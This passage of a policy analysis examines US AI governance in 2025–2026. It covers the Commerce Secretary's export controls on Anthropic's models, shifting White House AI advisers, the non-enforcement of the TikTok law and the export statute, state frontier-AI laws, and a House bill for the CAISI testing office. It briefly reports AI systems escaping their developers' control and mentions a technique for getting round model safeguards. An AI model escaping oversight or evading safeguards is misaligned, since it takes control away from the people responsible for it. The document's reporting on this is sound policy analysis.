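These two readings are compatible: the statute explains why the letter worked, and the officials' choices explain why Lutnick sent it. The lack of a law on advanced AI models explains better than either reading why he could act without publishing evidence, and why he restricted one company's models but left similar ones alone. ECRA has no test for when a model is too dangerous to sell, and its exemptions meant that Anthropic had no right to a hearing. Anthropic had itself asked for a law on advanced models. Two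 days before the letter, Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing and government power to block unsafe models, with protection against political favouritism. Some of Lutnick's critics in Congress also wanted the government to have strong powers. In August, Lieu's website carried an article titled *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026).

A law with hearings and published criteria might have been too slow if the danger had been as serious as Sacks believed. That is a good reason to allow emergency orders, but it does not explain why nobody had to justify this one afterwards. Rozenshtein thinks the letter's legal basis was plausible but still concludes that Congress needs to set standards and a process.

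### What Anthropic agreed to

When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he listed three commitments by Anthropic. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The detailed terms are not public. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised early access to models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for government research, and quick warnings about serious ways round the safeguards. The new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

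Much of this extended the voluntary testing that Anthropic already did with CAISI. The testing is less voluntary now, because Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments. He set no criteria for judging either condition and provided no way to appeal. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to settle. It had recently filed to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products.

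No general rule on access to AI models appears to have followed. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on model releases, but he also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The closest rule is the November 2026 one on remote computing, which controls chips and so does not address whether using a model is an export. ECRA requires the Commerce Secretary to report to Congress at least every 180 days on what he has done under its emerging technology section, so a report covering the June letter is due by 9 December 2026.

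## Who sets AI policy in the White House, and does it matter who holds the post?

Lutnick could take Anthropic's models offline because Congress had given the Commerce Department power over exports. White House staff have no comparable power over AI companies. They shape AI policy by advising the president and by persuading or overruling the departments. The lead role changes often, and since January 2025 it has passed from David Sacks to Susie Wiles to Jay Clayton. Congress did not create any of their posts to deal with AI.

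### What Congress gave OSTP

Congress founded OSTP in 1976, three years after President Nixon closed an earlier White House science office. President Kennedy had set up that office through a reorganisation plan, which took effect unless Congress objected, and Nixon used another plan to abolish it. Since the 1976 act, only Congress has been able to abolish OSTP, but a president can still neglect it. Trump's first director took office almost two years into his first term, and in the meantime the staff fell from about 135 under Obama to roughly 45.

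OSTP also has to compete with departments that have legal powers. An unnamed source quoted in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) described OSTP as a shop of "thinkers" without the Commerce Department's regulatory authority. A White House spokesperson called the reported rivalry "fake news", and OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, told reporters "We're one team." Whether or not the rivalry is real, OSTP does lack Commerce's regulatory authority.

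Congress tried to give OSTP a permanent role in AI through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The act required OSTP's director to establish or designate a National AI Initiative Office, appoint its head and give it "sufficient staff". The office was to coordinate federal AI research and act as a point of contact for agencies, universities and companies. The first Trump administration opened it in January 2021 with the computer scientist Lynne Parker as its head, and she stayed on under Biden until 2022.

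It is unclear whether anyone staffs the office now. It does not appear in the published accounts of AI policy disputes in 2026. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) listed the people running AI policy that June and named neither the initiative office nor Kratsios. The act sets no minimum number of staff, so an administration could comply by giving the title to an existing unit.

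The same defence bill also created the post of National Cyber Director. By June 2026 its holder, Sean Cairncross, was at the centre of the administration's arguments over AI. Congress gave both offices a legal basis on the same day, so the statute does not explain why only one of them mattered.

### Rights under Biden, competition under Trump

The sociologist Alondra Nelson ran OSTP for most of 2022, after its director resigned over his treatment of staff. Its main AI document from that period was the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in October 2022. The blueprint's five principles were safe systems, protection from discrimination by algorithms, privacy, an explanation when a system affects someone, and access to a human alternative. It was not binding, so Trump had nothing to revoke. Some of its ideas survive because Biden's budget office turned them into rules for agencies.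 Trump's 2025 replacement memo still requires agencies to offer people a way to appeal when a high-impact AI system affects them.

Arati Prabhakar, an engineer who had run the Pentagon's research agency, took over as the blueprint came out. Under her, OSTP worked on Biden's 2023 order and updated the federal plan for AI research, which Trump's officials began to replace in April 2025. She shared the lead on AI with Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on the subject, who coordinated much of the work on the order with Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff. Buchanan left with Biden in January 2025.

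Kratsios became director in March 2025. That July he, Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the AI Action Plan, which has more than 90 recommendations. The administration's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, groups them under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan recommended testing models for national security risks and funding research into how AI systems work, so it broke with Biden's policy less than its emphasis on winning a race suggests.

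OSTP has had more success with science than with safety. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research, by executive order. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for it. OSTP also released a report on American scientific discovery that month and a joint statement with other G20 governments in September. It has still not replaced the framework for screening DNA orders.

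We cannot tell from these differences how much the directors mattered, because the president changed too. Kratsios's career is a better clue. He was the government's chief technology officer in 2020, when Trump ordered agencies to make their use of AI "trustworthy". Five years later, under the same president, he was promoting American dominance. His priorities, or at least his public emphasis, changed with the president's agenda.

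### Who holds the posts now

| Post | Basis | Earlier holders | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSTP director | Statute, with a Senate vote | Arati Prabhakar, to January 2025 | Michael Kratsios |
| Head of the National AI Initiative Office | Statute | Lynne Parker, to 2022 | Unclear |
| President's AI adviser | President's choice | Ben Buchanan, to January 2025; David Sacks, to early 2026 | Jay Clayton |
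| National Cyber Director | Statute, with a Senate vote | Sean Cairncross, to November 2026 | Kirsten Davies, acting |
| White House chief of staff | President's choice | Susie Wiles, to November 2026 | Stephen Miller |

Sacks, a venture investor, moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an outside panel he was co-chairing in May. Sriram Krishnan, who had helped shape the Action Plan, planned to leave at the end of June to start an institution working on AI policy, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026).

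Wiles then became the main coordinator. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls her the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for the eight months before she left. Trump replaced her with Miller from 9 November, days after Republicans lost control of Congress in the midterm elections.

Cairncross's departure became public ten days later, and accounts of it conflict. Two sources told Axios that it was amicable, and that he did not want to serve another two years and was leaving in time for the Senate to confirm a successor before Democrats take control in January. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) cites reports that Miller pushed him out for lacking the credentials for the job. A person close to the White House told The Jerusalem Post that the president "fully supported" firing him (*White House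 cyber director Sean Cairncross 'fired' by Donald Trump*).

The second and third accounts fit the circumstances better. Naming only an acting replacement, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, would be odd if the White House wanted a quick confirmation. Cairncross had also lost his patron, Wiles. *Top White House Cybersecurity Official Steps Down* (Cameron and Volz, 2026) reports that colleagues saw him as close to Wiles and that he seemed increasingly sidelined on AI after Clayton's appointment. He left within six weeks of the October report that senior CAISI officials would answer to him and Kratsios.

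### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump promised in September to appoint an AI "czar", Washington slang for an adviser who coordinates policy across departments. *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a candidate. Trump chose Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and announced on 4 October that he would lead a Super Intelligence Force. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members.

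Accounts differ on who leads the White House's AI task force with Clayton. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, while *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, as a co-chair. Both could be right if there are three leaders. The task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days to make recommendations, which puts its deadline in the first half of February 2027.

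Clayton's legal powers as intelligence director concern the intelligence agencies, and the Force can only advise. But his appointment shows how a president can bypass the Senate. The Senate had already confirmed Clayton, Kupor and Davies for other jobs, so Trump could give them new responsibilities without another vote. Democrats will soon be able to block Trump's nominees, but they will find it harder to stop him from reassigning people already in office.

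Kupor argued to Axios that rigid legislation could become obsolete almost immediately. He and other officials favour company self-policing, with outside auditors and reporting directly to corporate boards. They think this arrangement would have serious consequences under securities law, which penalises companies that mislead investors. The approach may suit Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, but it still depends on a statute. It also protects investors better than it protects others an AI system might harm.

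### Three disputes

Chip sales to China divided Trump's advisers in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that before Trump met Xi Jinping in October, Rubio, Lutnick and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, advised him against letting Nvidia sell its most advanced chips to China. Sacks had argued that selling some American chips there would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. In December Trump gave each side part of what it wanted by allowing sales of the H200, which was not Nvidia's best chip.

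The dispute over testing models before release shows more clearly what an adviser can do. Trump had brought technology executives to the White House for a signing ceremony on 21 May 2026, then cancelled it. Sacks no longer held a government post, but he had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated he would not oppose it. According to Fortune (2026), he later told Trump that voluntary vetting would become a licensing regime in practice. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) cites a Politico report that he did so by phone.

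Sacks may not have acted alone. QOSHE's *Trump's last-minute AI order switch exposes White House divides* (2026), a copy of an article from The Hill, reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump. Trump explained that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. The draft reportedly provided for 90 days of testing, but the order he signed twelve days later allows up to 30. Sacks and the executives probably delayed and weakened the order, but they did not stop it.

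Bessent had more influence over who would run the testing. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had complained that Cairncross was too slow to respond to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, and that the two disagreed over their responsibilities. The final order put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse and gave the cyber director's office only a consulting role. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, CSIS asks whether the agencies with the most technical expertise will lead the work. It also notes that the order gives the White House chief of staff a part in deciding which models the tests cover. That role has presumably passed from Wiles to Miller.

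Sacks lost the next argument, in late June, when the White House asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Sacks objected on X that Trump had promised a pro-innovation strategy, and wrote, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (quoted in Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). OpenAI released the model in stages anyway. Sacks had the same informal role under the same president as in May, but officials had since seen Amazon's findings on Fable 5, and Lutnick had already restricted one company.

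### Advisers, the president, companies or events?

Security events best explain the timing of the policy changes. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House, which had promised to free AI from government constraints, was preparing to act as a gatekeeper. Axios attributed the change to models that can find security flaws with unusual speed, beginning with Mythos. Staff changes are a competing explanation. Sacks stepped back at about the same time, and Schwartz's *Trump’s AI Agenda Collides With Reality* lists staff turnover and turf battles among the causes. But even Sacks said in May that "we need to take steps now to harden our systems", according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). And Bessent and Wiles were already in office throughout 2025, when the administration showed little interest in organising tests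 of American models.

Reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control prompted Trump to act again in September. He asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, ABC News reported, and then appointed Clayton. Gold argues in an opinion piece, *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems* (2026), that the promise of a czar was an attempt to smooth over bad publicity. That may be so, but the publicity came from real incidents.

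The president's preferences, rather than events, explain why the response was so often voluntary. Trump rejected compulsory licensing in the June order and still chose self-policing in September, although the news about AI had become more alarming in between. Lutnick's controls on Anthropic were the main exception, and they lasted 18 days. Kupor told Axios that there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else. That is hard to believe of the advisers' views, but it may fairly describe what they can get approved.

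Company lobbying explains some individual decisions better than the overall direction, because the companies wanted different things. Sacks and others in the industry opposed a testing order they thought would slow releases. Amazon took its concerns about a rival's model to Bessent, and officials then restricted the model. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wanted mandatory testing, met with Wiles and Bessent in April, while the Pentagon was still blacklisting the company, according to Axios. The companies' access depended on which officials would see them, so a change of personnel can help one company at the expense of another. Officials also go to work for the companies. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, left the White House in June and joined OpenAI in October.

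Advisers have mattered most in settling details the president leaves open, such as the length of a review or the department in charge. Those details can be important, since 30 days of testing may miss a danger that 90 days would find. But an adviser's influence has depended more on access to Trump than on the post. Sacks helped stop a signing ceremony when he held no post, while Cairncross held a Senate-confirmed post established by statute and still lost control of the subject.

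Miller's arrival should make it easier to separate the adviser's effect from the president's, because Trump and the June order have stayed the same. If the White House changes which models it tests, or how strictly it tests them, before the Force makes its recommendations, Miller is more likely to be the cause than if the change comes after another serious AI incident or once Democrats control the Senate.

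## Do statutes hold when officials decline to carry them out?

A president can move AI policy from one adviser to another because most of their jobs are not set by statute. A statute should be harder to set aside, but the strongest objection to relying on legislation is that someone in the executive branch still has to carry it out. Officials have illustrated the problem several times since January 2025, most clearly with TikTok and also with ECRA, the statute that authorizes the chip controls.

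### The TikTok law

In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act by wide bipartisan margins. It barred American companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, had sold it. The president could extend the deadline once, by 90 days, and only if a sale was under way. An app store that broke the law risked a penalty of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the act unanimously two days before the deadline.

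TikTok went dark for several hours. Trump then took office and signed an order to keep it running while his administration looked for a buyer. Three more orders followed "without a clear legal basis", according to Fortune (2025). OPB's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets* (2026) reports five extensions, probably because it includes an order of 25 September 2025 issued with the outline of a deal. The act also required the Justice Department to investigate violations, but the department took no public action to do so.

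Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until 13 February 2025, by which time they had letters from the Justice Department. Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok* quotes the assurance that the companies could serve TikTok "without incurring any legal liability". In April Pam Bondi, then attorney general, went further, telling them the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them.

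Bondi argued that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs, and that the act should be read as not limiting those duties. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government’s Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, replied that the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and that courts read exceptions into a statute only when its wording is ambiguous. He accepted that a president's foreign affairs powers can occasionally defeat a statute. The Supreme Court has held, for example, that Congress cannot make a president contradict his own position on the status of Jerusalem, but that ruling covered only the recognition of foreign states and their territory. Executive Functions' *An Authority to License Illegal Conduct* warns that Bondi's reasoning would let a president ignore hundreds of statutes that touch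 on foreign relations or security. Most laws on advanced AI would be among them.

ByteDance eventually gave up majority ownership. On 22 January 2026, a day before the last pause ran out, it closed a deal that gave Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX a combined 45% of a new American company, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). The act requires a sale to end foreign control and rule out continuing operational ties, but leaves the president to judge whether it does, according to the Justice Department's *Foreign Adversary Apps*. Opponents say ByteDance kept the recommendation algorithm, the shopping and marketing businesses and a board seat. Trump had already ignored the deadline, and if they are right, he then approved a sale that did not meet the act's requirements.

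### Deadlines and fees in the export statute

ECRA is vague about how fast BIS must decide on licences. Its licensing section requires decisions in "an expeditious manner" and expresses the "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force, that BIS should generally finish within 30 days.

The 90-day limit that critics cite is set only by a regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, and many delays don't count toward it. BIS does not have to count the time it spends checking a foreign buyer through official channels, for instance, or any time the applicant has agreed to wait. If another department fails to respond within 30 days, the regulation treats it as having no objection, but it sets no such consequence when BIS itself decides late.

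The bureau's 62-day average in 2025 was about twice what Congress hoped for, but its 38-day average in 2023 also missed that target, and neither violates the statute. Exporters have reported that officials hold applications indefinitely, which may breach the regulation. This case shows weak drafting more than defiance, because the word "expeditious" gives a court almost no standard to apply.

Congress was much more precise about reporting. The U.S. Code requires the Commerce Secretary to send it an unclassified report by 31 December each year on the previous fiscal year, including licence processing times. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren was still asking for the 2024 report, in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published. If she meant the report on fiscal 2024, it was due three weeks before Biden left office, so officials of both parties failed to deliver it. The 2025 report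 did appear, but the statute provides no penalty for failing to deliver one.

ECRA's plainest provision is its ban on fees. BIS may not charge anything "in connection with" a licence application, whether for accepting it, handling it or deciding it. In August 2025 the administration nevertheless arranged to take 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from certain chip sales to China. Several former officials told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that this conflicted with the ban. A BIS official noted that the licences did not list the payment as a condition. That may have been the government's best defence, but it is weak, because "in connection with" is broad and the companies would hardly have offered the money without the licences.

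When Trump allowed H200 sales to China that December, he wanted 25% of the revenue, and the government sought it by a new method. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a BIS rule of 13 January that eased licensing and a presidential proclamation the same week that put a 25% tariff on imports of advanced chips meant for customers outside the United States. Chips made in Taiwan had to pass through the United States for testing before going on to China, according to a Reuters report cited in HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*. This made them imports that the government could tax.

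ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the tariff may let the government collect the 25% without breaching ECRA's fee ban. It would also help avoid the Constitution's ban on taxing exports. On this reading, ECRA changed how the government sought its share but did not stop it from seeking one, because officials found another statute, the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, that was loose enough for the purpose.

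### Who can sue

To sue in federal court, a person needs standing: a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Wanting officials to obey the law is not enough. This makes non-enforcement hard to challenge, because it usually benefits the companies directly involved and spreads any harm thinly across the public. Nvidia, for example, had little reason to sue over a charge that reopened the Chinese market to it.

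The main TikTok lawsuit shows how hard it is for plaintiffs to find grounds to sue. Two software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors Alphabet and Meta brought it in March 2026, and a former ByteDance employee joined them in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. The plaintiffs say the sale hurt the engineers' investments and cost the employee his job. They also allege that Trump turned down a bid that complied with the act and was $6 billion higher, because the bidders had not contributed to him financially.

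The government argues that shareholders cannot sue over harm to a company, that ByteDance, not the government, dismissed the employee, and that the plaintiffs missed a 90-day deadline that began with the September 2025 order. The plaintiffs say the 90 days began in January 2026, when Trump approved the sale. In July the appeals court in Washington left these objections to the judges who will hear the whole case. The case was still open in mid-November, 22 months after TikTok's deadline.

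The plaintiffs also have to overcome a presumption, dating from the Supreme Court's 1985 ruling in *Heckler v. Chaney*, that courts do not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Their best argument is that the TikTok act requires the attorney general to investigate violations. Courts have a stronger basis for reviewing inaction when a law says an official "shall" do something than when it only allows it.

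Exporters waiting for licences have a clearer injury but a weaker claim. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a court order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably, but 50 U.S.C. 4821, which also freed Lutnick from having to give Anthropic a hearing, removes that remedy for export controls. An exporter can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside their powers, but courts seldom accept the second argument. Exporters also have a reason not to sue BIS, because they will need it to approve their next applications.

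Even plaintiffs who get into court can lose because officials change course or cite national security. In August 2026 the appeals court in Washington threw out an order against the administration's freeze on federal grants and loans because the White House budget office had already withdrawn the memo behind it (Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*). Lutnick's withdrawal of the Anthropic controls left that customer's lawsuit in much the same position. In September a divided panel of the same appeals court accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons for excluding Anthropic's models from its supply chain (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). A judge in a separate case had ruled for Anthropic a month earlier.

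### What Congress can do about it

Congress can hold hearings, but the majority party controls the witness list and the subpoenas. In June 2026 the Democratic senators Warren and Andy Kim called on Lutnick to testify about a loophole that may have let overseas units of Chinese firms buy advanced chips, the South China Morning Post reported in *Senators blast Trump for allowing AI chips to be sent to overseas*. Lutnick's hearing before their committee is set for 17 December, more than six months later and after the Nvidia scandal turned some Republicans against him. Warren will probably chair the committee from January, when Democrats take control of the Senate.

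Congress can also attach conditions to funding, but these are better at stopping an agency than at making it act, since officials who don't want to do something won't mind losing the funds for it. Congress sometimes weakens its own instructions. The U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires a yearly report on licence applications involving blacklisted companies in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. But Commerce has to produce it only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so a reluctant secretary could cite a lack of funds for not doing so.

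### What the statutes still achieved

A minority party in Congress generally cannot compel an agency to hand over documents, but ECRA makes an exception. Under the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* (2019), BIS must give a committee with jurisdiction any information it has obtained under the export rules if either the chairman or the senior minority member asks. Warren and her House counterpart, Gregory Meeks, used this power in December 2025 to demand the H200 licence records by 12 January, according to Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025).

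Commerce complied, but nearly two months late, according to Warren and Meeks. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Meeks Statement on Trump Administration’s Approval of Advanced AI Chip Sales* came after Nvidia had disclosed the first approval. They had asked for a briefing before BIS approved any sale, so the records came too late to influence the decision. They said the records had made them "more concerned than ever" but could not say why, because ECRA forbids members to reveal confidential licence information unless the full committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest. A minority member can therefore learn what officials did but needs majority votes to tell the public.

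Warren used the power again in July 2026, over a regulation that Commerce had stopped enforcing (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). After the Chinese company Huawei used a front company to order what may have been millions of chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Biden's officials told chip factories to presume that advanced chips need a licence unless the factory has vetted the customer. That presumption relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. Warren argues that when Trump's officials abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, they also disabled the presumption, apparently by accident.

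Warren gave BIS until 7 August to hand over its letters to companies, the licence files and the factories' quarterly reports. Her letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, also asked for drafts of a June guidance document. BIS had first posted the document under a file name that referred to the factory rule, then renamed the file. The chip rule of November 2026 tightened the requirements for factories, though it is unclear whether Warren's demand influenced it.

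The 2025 reporting law was meant to make some of this disclosure routine. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out that congressional committees could already request everything the law provides, but they no longer have to ask. The change may matter most when both parties' leaders on a committee are reluctant to embarrass the administration.

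Statutes also made it harder for officials to get their way. Trump had to keep renewing the TikTok pause in public, and some of the country's largest companies wanted written assurances before they would rely on it. Lawfare observed in early 2025 that such assurances are unenforceable, but also that nothing stopped Trump from renewing the pause repeatedly. The burden on him was bearable, but it was heavier for the companies, which risked a later government enforcing the act against them.

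That risk remains. Rozenshtein thinks Bondi's letters would probably not bind a later administration, and the usual time limit for federal civil penalties is five years. A president who takes office in January 2029 would have about a year to act on violations from January 2025, and longer for later ones. A case against Apple seems unlikely, because it would be hard to persuade a judge to punish the company for relying on the attorney general's written assurances. But the act will still be law under the next president without a new vote, whereas Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office.

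### State laws

Federal officials cannot suspend a state law by declining to enforce it. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
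|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations | Much the same companies |
| What they must publish | A framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model | A safety framework |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report to the state within 72 hours |
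| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The computing threshold is the one BIS proposed for its reporting rule under Biden. California also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Neither state can block a release, and neither controls exports or takes part in the federal government's classified tests, so their laws replace only part of what a federal statute could do.

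Trump tried to remove such laws with an order in December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and Bondi set it up in January 2026. It also directed the Commerce Secretary to list state laws that the administration considers onerous, and to withhold some broadband grants from the states that have them. The order could not cancel either act, because only Congress, a court or the state itself can do that. A state law can lose in court if it conflicts with federal law, but there is very little federal law on advanced AI. The administration's other main arguments, that state laws burden interstate commerce or force companies to speak, do not need a federal AI statute. The speech argument may be the more serious threat to laws that work mainly by requiring disclosure.

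Congress could settle the matter by overriding state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In his order, Trump asked his advisers to draft legislation for a national framework, acknowledging that he could not impose one himself.

State laws also depend on officials willing to enforce them. Only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties, and an attorney general who relied on the AI industry's support might hesitate to do so. But voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor and the president, so a change of administration in Washington does not decide whether the law is enforced. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and if a company punishes them for it, they can sue without waiting for the attorney general.

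## What would a statute for the testing office fix?

States can make developers publish safety plans, but only Congress can put CAISI into federal law. The bill that has advanced furthest is the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee sent to the full House by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. It would give CAISI a legal mandate, a place in interagency talks and a stronger claim to funding. But had it been in force at the start of the year, it would have prevented very little of what happened to the office. The Commerce Department could still have dropped a director within days, left the post empty for months and let White House officials stop the reports on models.

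### The main clauses

Obernolte sponsored the bill, joined by three other Republicans, including the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, and one Democrat, Valerie Foushee, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' record of the bill. The terms below come from a 16 June draft of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). According to the House Science Committee's record of the vote, members then adopted a substitute with technical changes and added work on standards for AI agents, on how models reach their answers, and on AI systems that do AI research by themselves.

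The Commerce Secretary would have 60 days to establish the office inside NIST and three months to appoint a director. The director would need suitable experience but not Senate confirmation. The draft sets no term of office and no limit on dismissal.

The director's duties are more specific. The director "shall" evaluate advanced models from American companies and foreign adversaries, and must set up a process for voluntary testing agreements. Those agreements can cover classified tests, which Trump's June order assigned to other agencies. The director would have 180 days to define which models count as "covered frontier systems". Under the June order, the head of the NSA makes a very similar decision, so the government could end up with two official lists.

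The director would have to publish standards and guidelines but could choose whether to publish evaluations of particular models. CAISI could not release a developer's information without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local body could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. A separate clause would deny the director any power to make or enforce rules.

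The Secretary could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal civil service rules, on salaries up to the vice president's. The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but the section expires five years after enactment. If Trump signed it in January 2027, the legal basis would lapse in January 2032, eight months before the last authorised year ends. MeriTalk reported that Obernolte had earlier said he wanted to make the office's work permanent, so the expiry date looks like a concession.

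### The events of 2026 against the text

| Event | Relevant clause | Would the bill have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| New name in the autumn | Congress fixes the name | On paper only |
| Loss of Collin Burns within days | The Secretary appoints the director, with no fixed term | No |
| No permanent director since July | The Secretary must appoint one within three months of enactment | No, because the deadline applies only once |
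| Pause in publishing reports on models | The director "may" publish evaluations | Only if the director had resisted |
| Informal reporting to the White House | The director joins interagency talks and may write to White House offices | No |

The renaming is the easiest of these to stop and the least important. Officials cannot change a name that Congress has enacted, but they can use another one in public. In September 2025 Trump let the Defense Department call itself the Department of War, but Congress's defence bill for 2027 still uses the legal name. H.R. 9363 would give the office its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, though the draft's table of contents still uses the second.

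If a statute doesn't address dismissal, the official who appoints someone can normally remove them too. Lutnick's department could therefore still have changed its mind about Burns. The experience requirement would not have prevented this, because it limits only whom the Secretary can choose. The vacancy after Chris Fall's resignation would also have been lawful. Even if a court applied the three-month deadline to every vacancy, the department would have missed it in October and faced no penalty under the bill.

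The publication clause is the most disappointing. It gives the decision to publish to the director, not the White House, so a director ordered to stop could have cited the law and refused. But the Secretary could have replaced that director the same day. The bill requires publication only of general guidance, which CAISI kept publishing through the pause without a law requiring it.

The consent rule could also make the current imbalance worse. CAISI can test the Chinese models it has been reporting on without the developers' help, because anyone can download them. To test an unreleased American model, it needs the company's cooperation and often confidential details. It isn't clear whether the office's test results would count as information that the company "provided". If they do, an American developer could block an unflattering report, but a Chinese developer could not.

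The bill would give White House staff more contact with CAISI. The director "shall be included" in any White House process on AI policy and may send recommendations directly to the National Security Council and OSTP. A Secretary could cite that clause to justify having CAISI officials report to Kratsios. Because the bill places CAISI in NIST, moving all of it to the White House would take another law, but lending it three senior officials would not.

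One clause might have affected Lutnick's letter restricting Anthropic's models. Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that CAISI had evaluated the risks behind the letter. If that evaluation used information Anthropic had given the office, Anthropic could have argued that the bill barred the department from using it to impose a licence. Lutnick could have replied that the warning came from Amazon. The clause should make companies more willing to share information, but it could also stop officials from acting on a danger that a company's disclosures revealed.

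### What the bill would add

The most solid gain is that a Commerce Secretary could no longer abolish the office by announcement. On the January 2027 timetable, that protection would last through the change of president in January 2029. Staff could also cite a legal duty if an appointee told them to test only Chinese models.

The bill would give CAISI's director a place in interagency talks, which might have mattered in June 2026, when Trump's order gave other agencies the lead on testing. The president could still have chosen other agencies to lead, but the director would have been in the discussions. The director would also have a right to join the Super Intelligence Force's work, if the force counts as a process the White House convened.

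Each year the Secretary would have to send two congressional committees a report on the office's budget, goals, consultations and staff shortages, and on new AI capabilities that could affect national security. Such reports would have told Congress about departures it instead learned of from the press. But the Secretary would not have to list evaluations that the office had finished and withheld. BIS has a similar reporting duty under ECRA, and officials of both parties have missed its deadlines.

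The authorisation would not itself fund CAISI, but it would make CAISI's funding easier to defend. House rules let any member object when a spending bill funds something no law has authorised, although party leaders usually waive the rule.

Obernolte's amendment to raise the sum to $100 million a year would have allowed CAISI slightly more than its British counterpart gets. He withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much the office needed and that the right figure would be clearer when the bill was ready for the floor, Roll Call reported. He withdrew another amendment, to lift the limit of 15 experts, for much the same reason. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, withdrew one that would have authorised repayment of loans, presumably including the one that has been funding CAISI.

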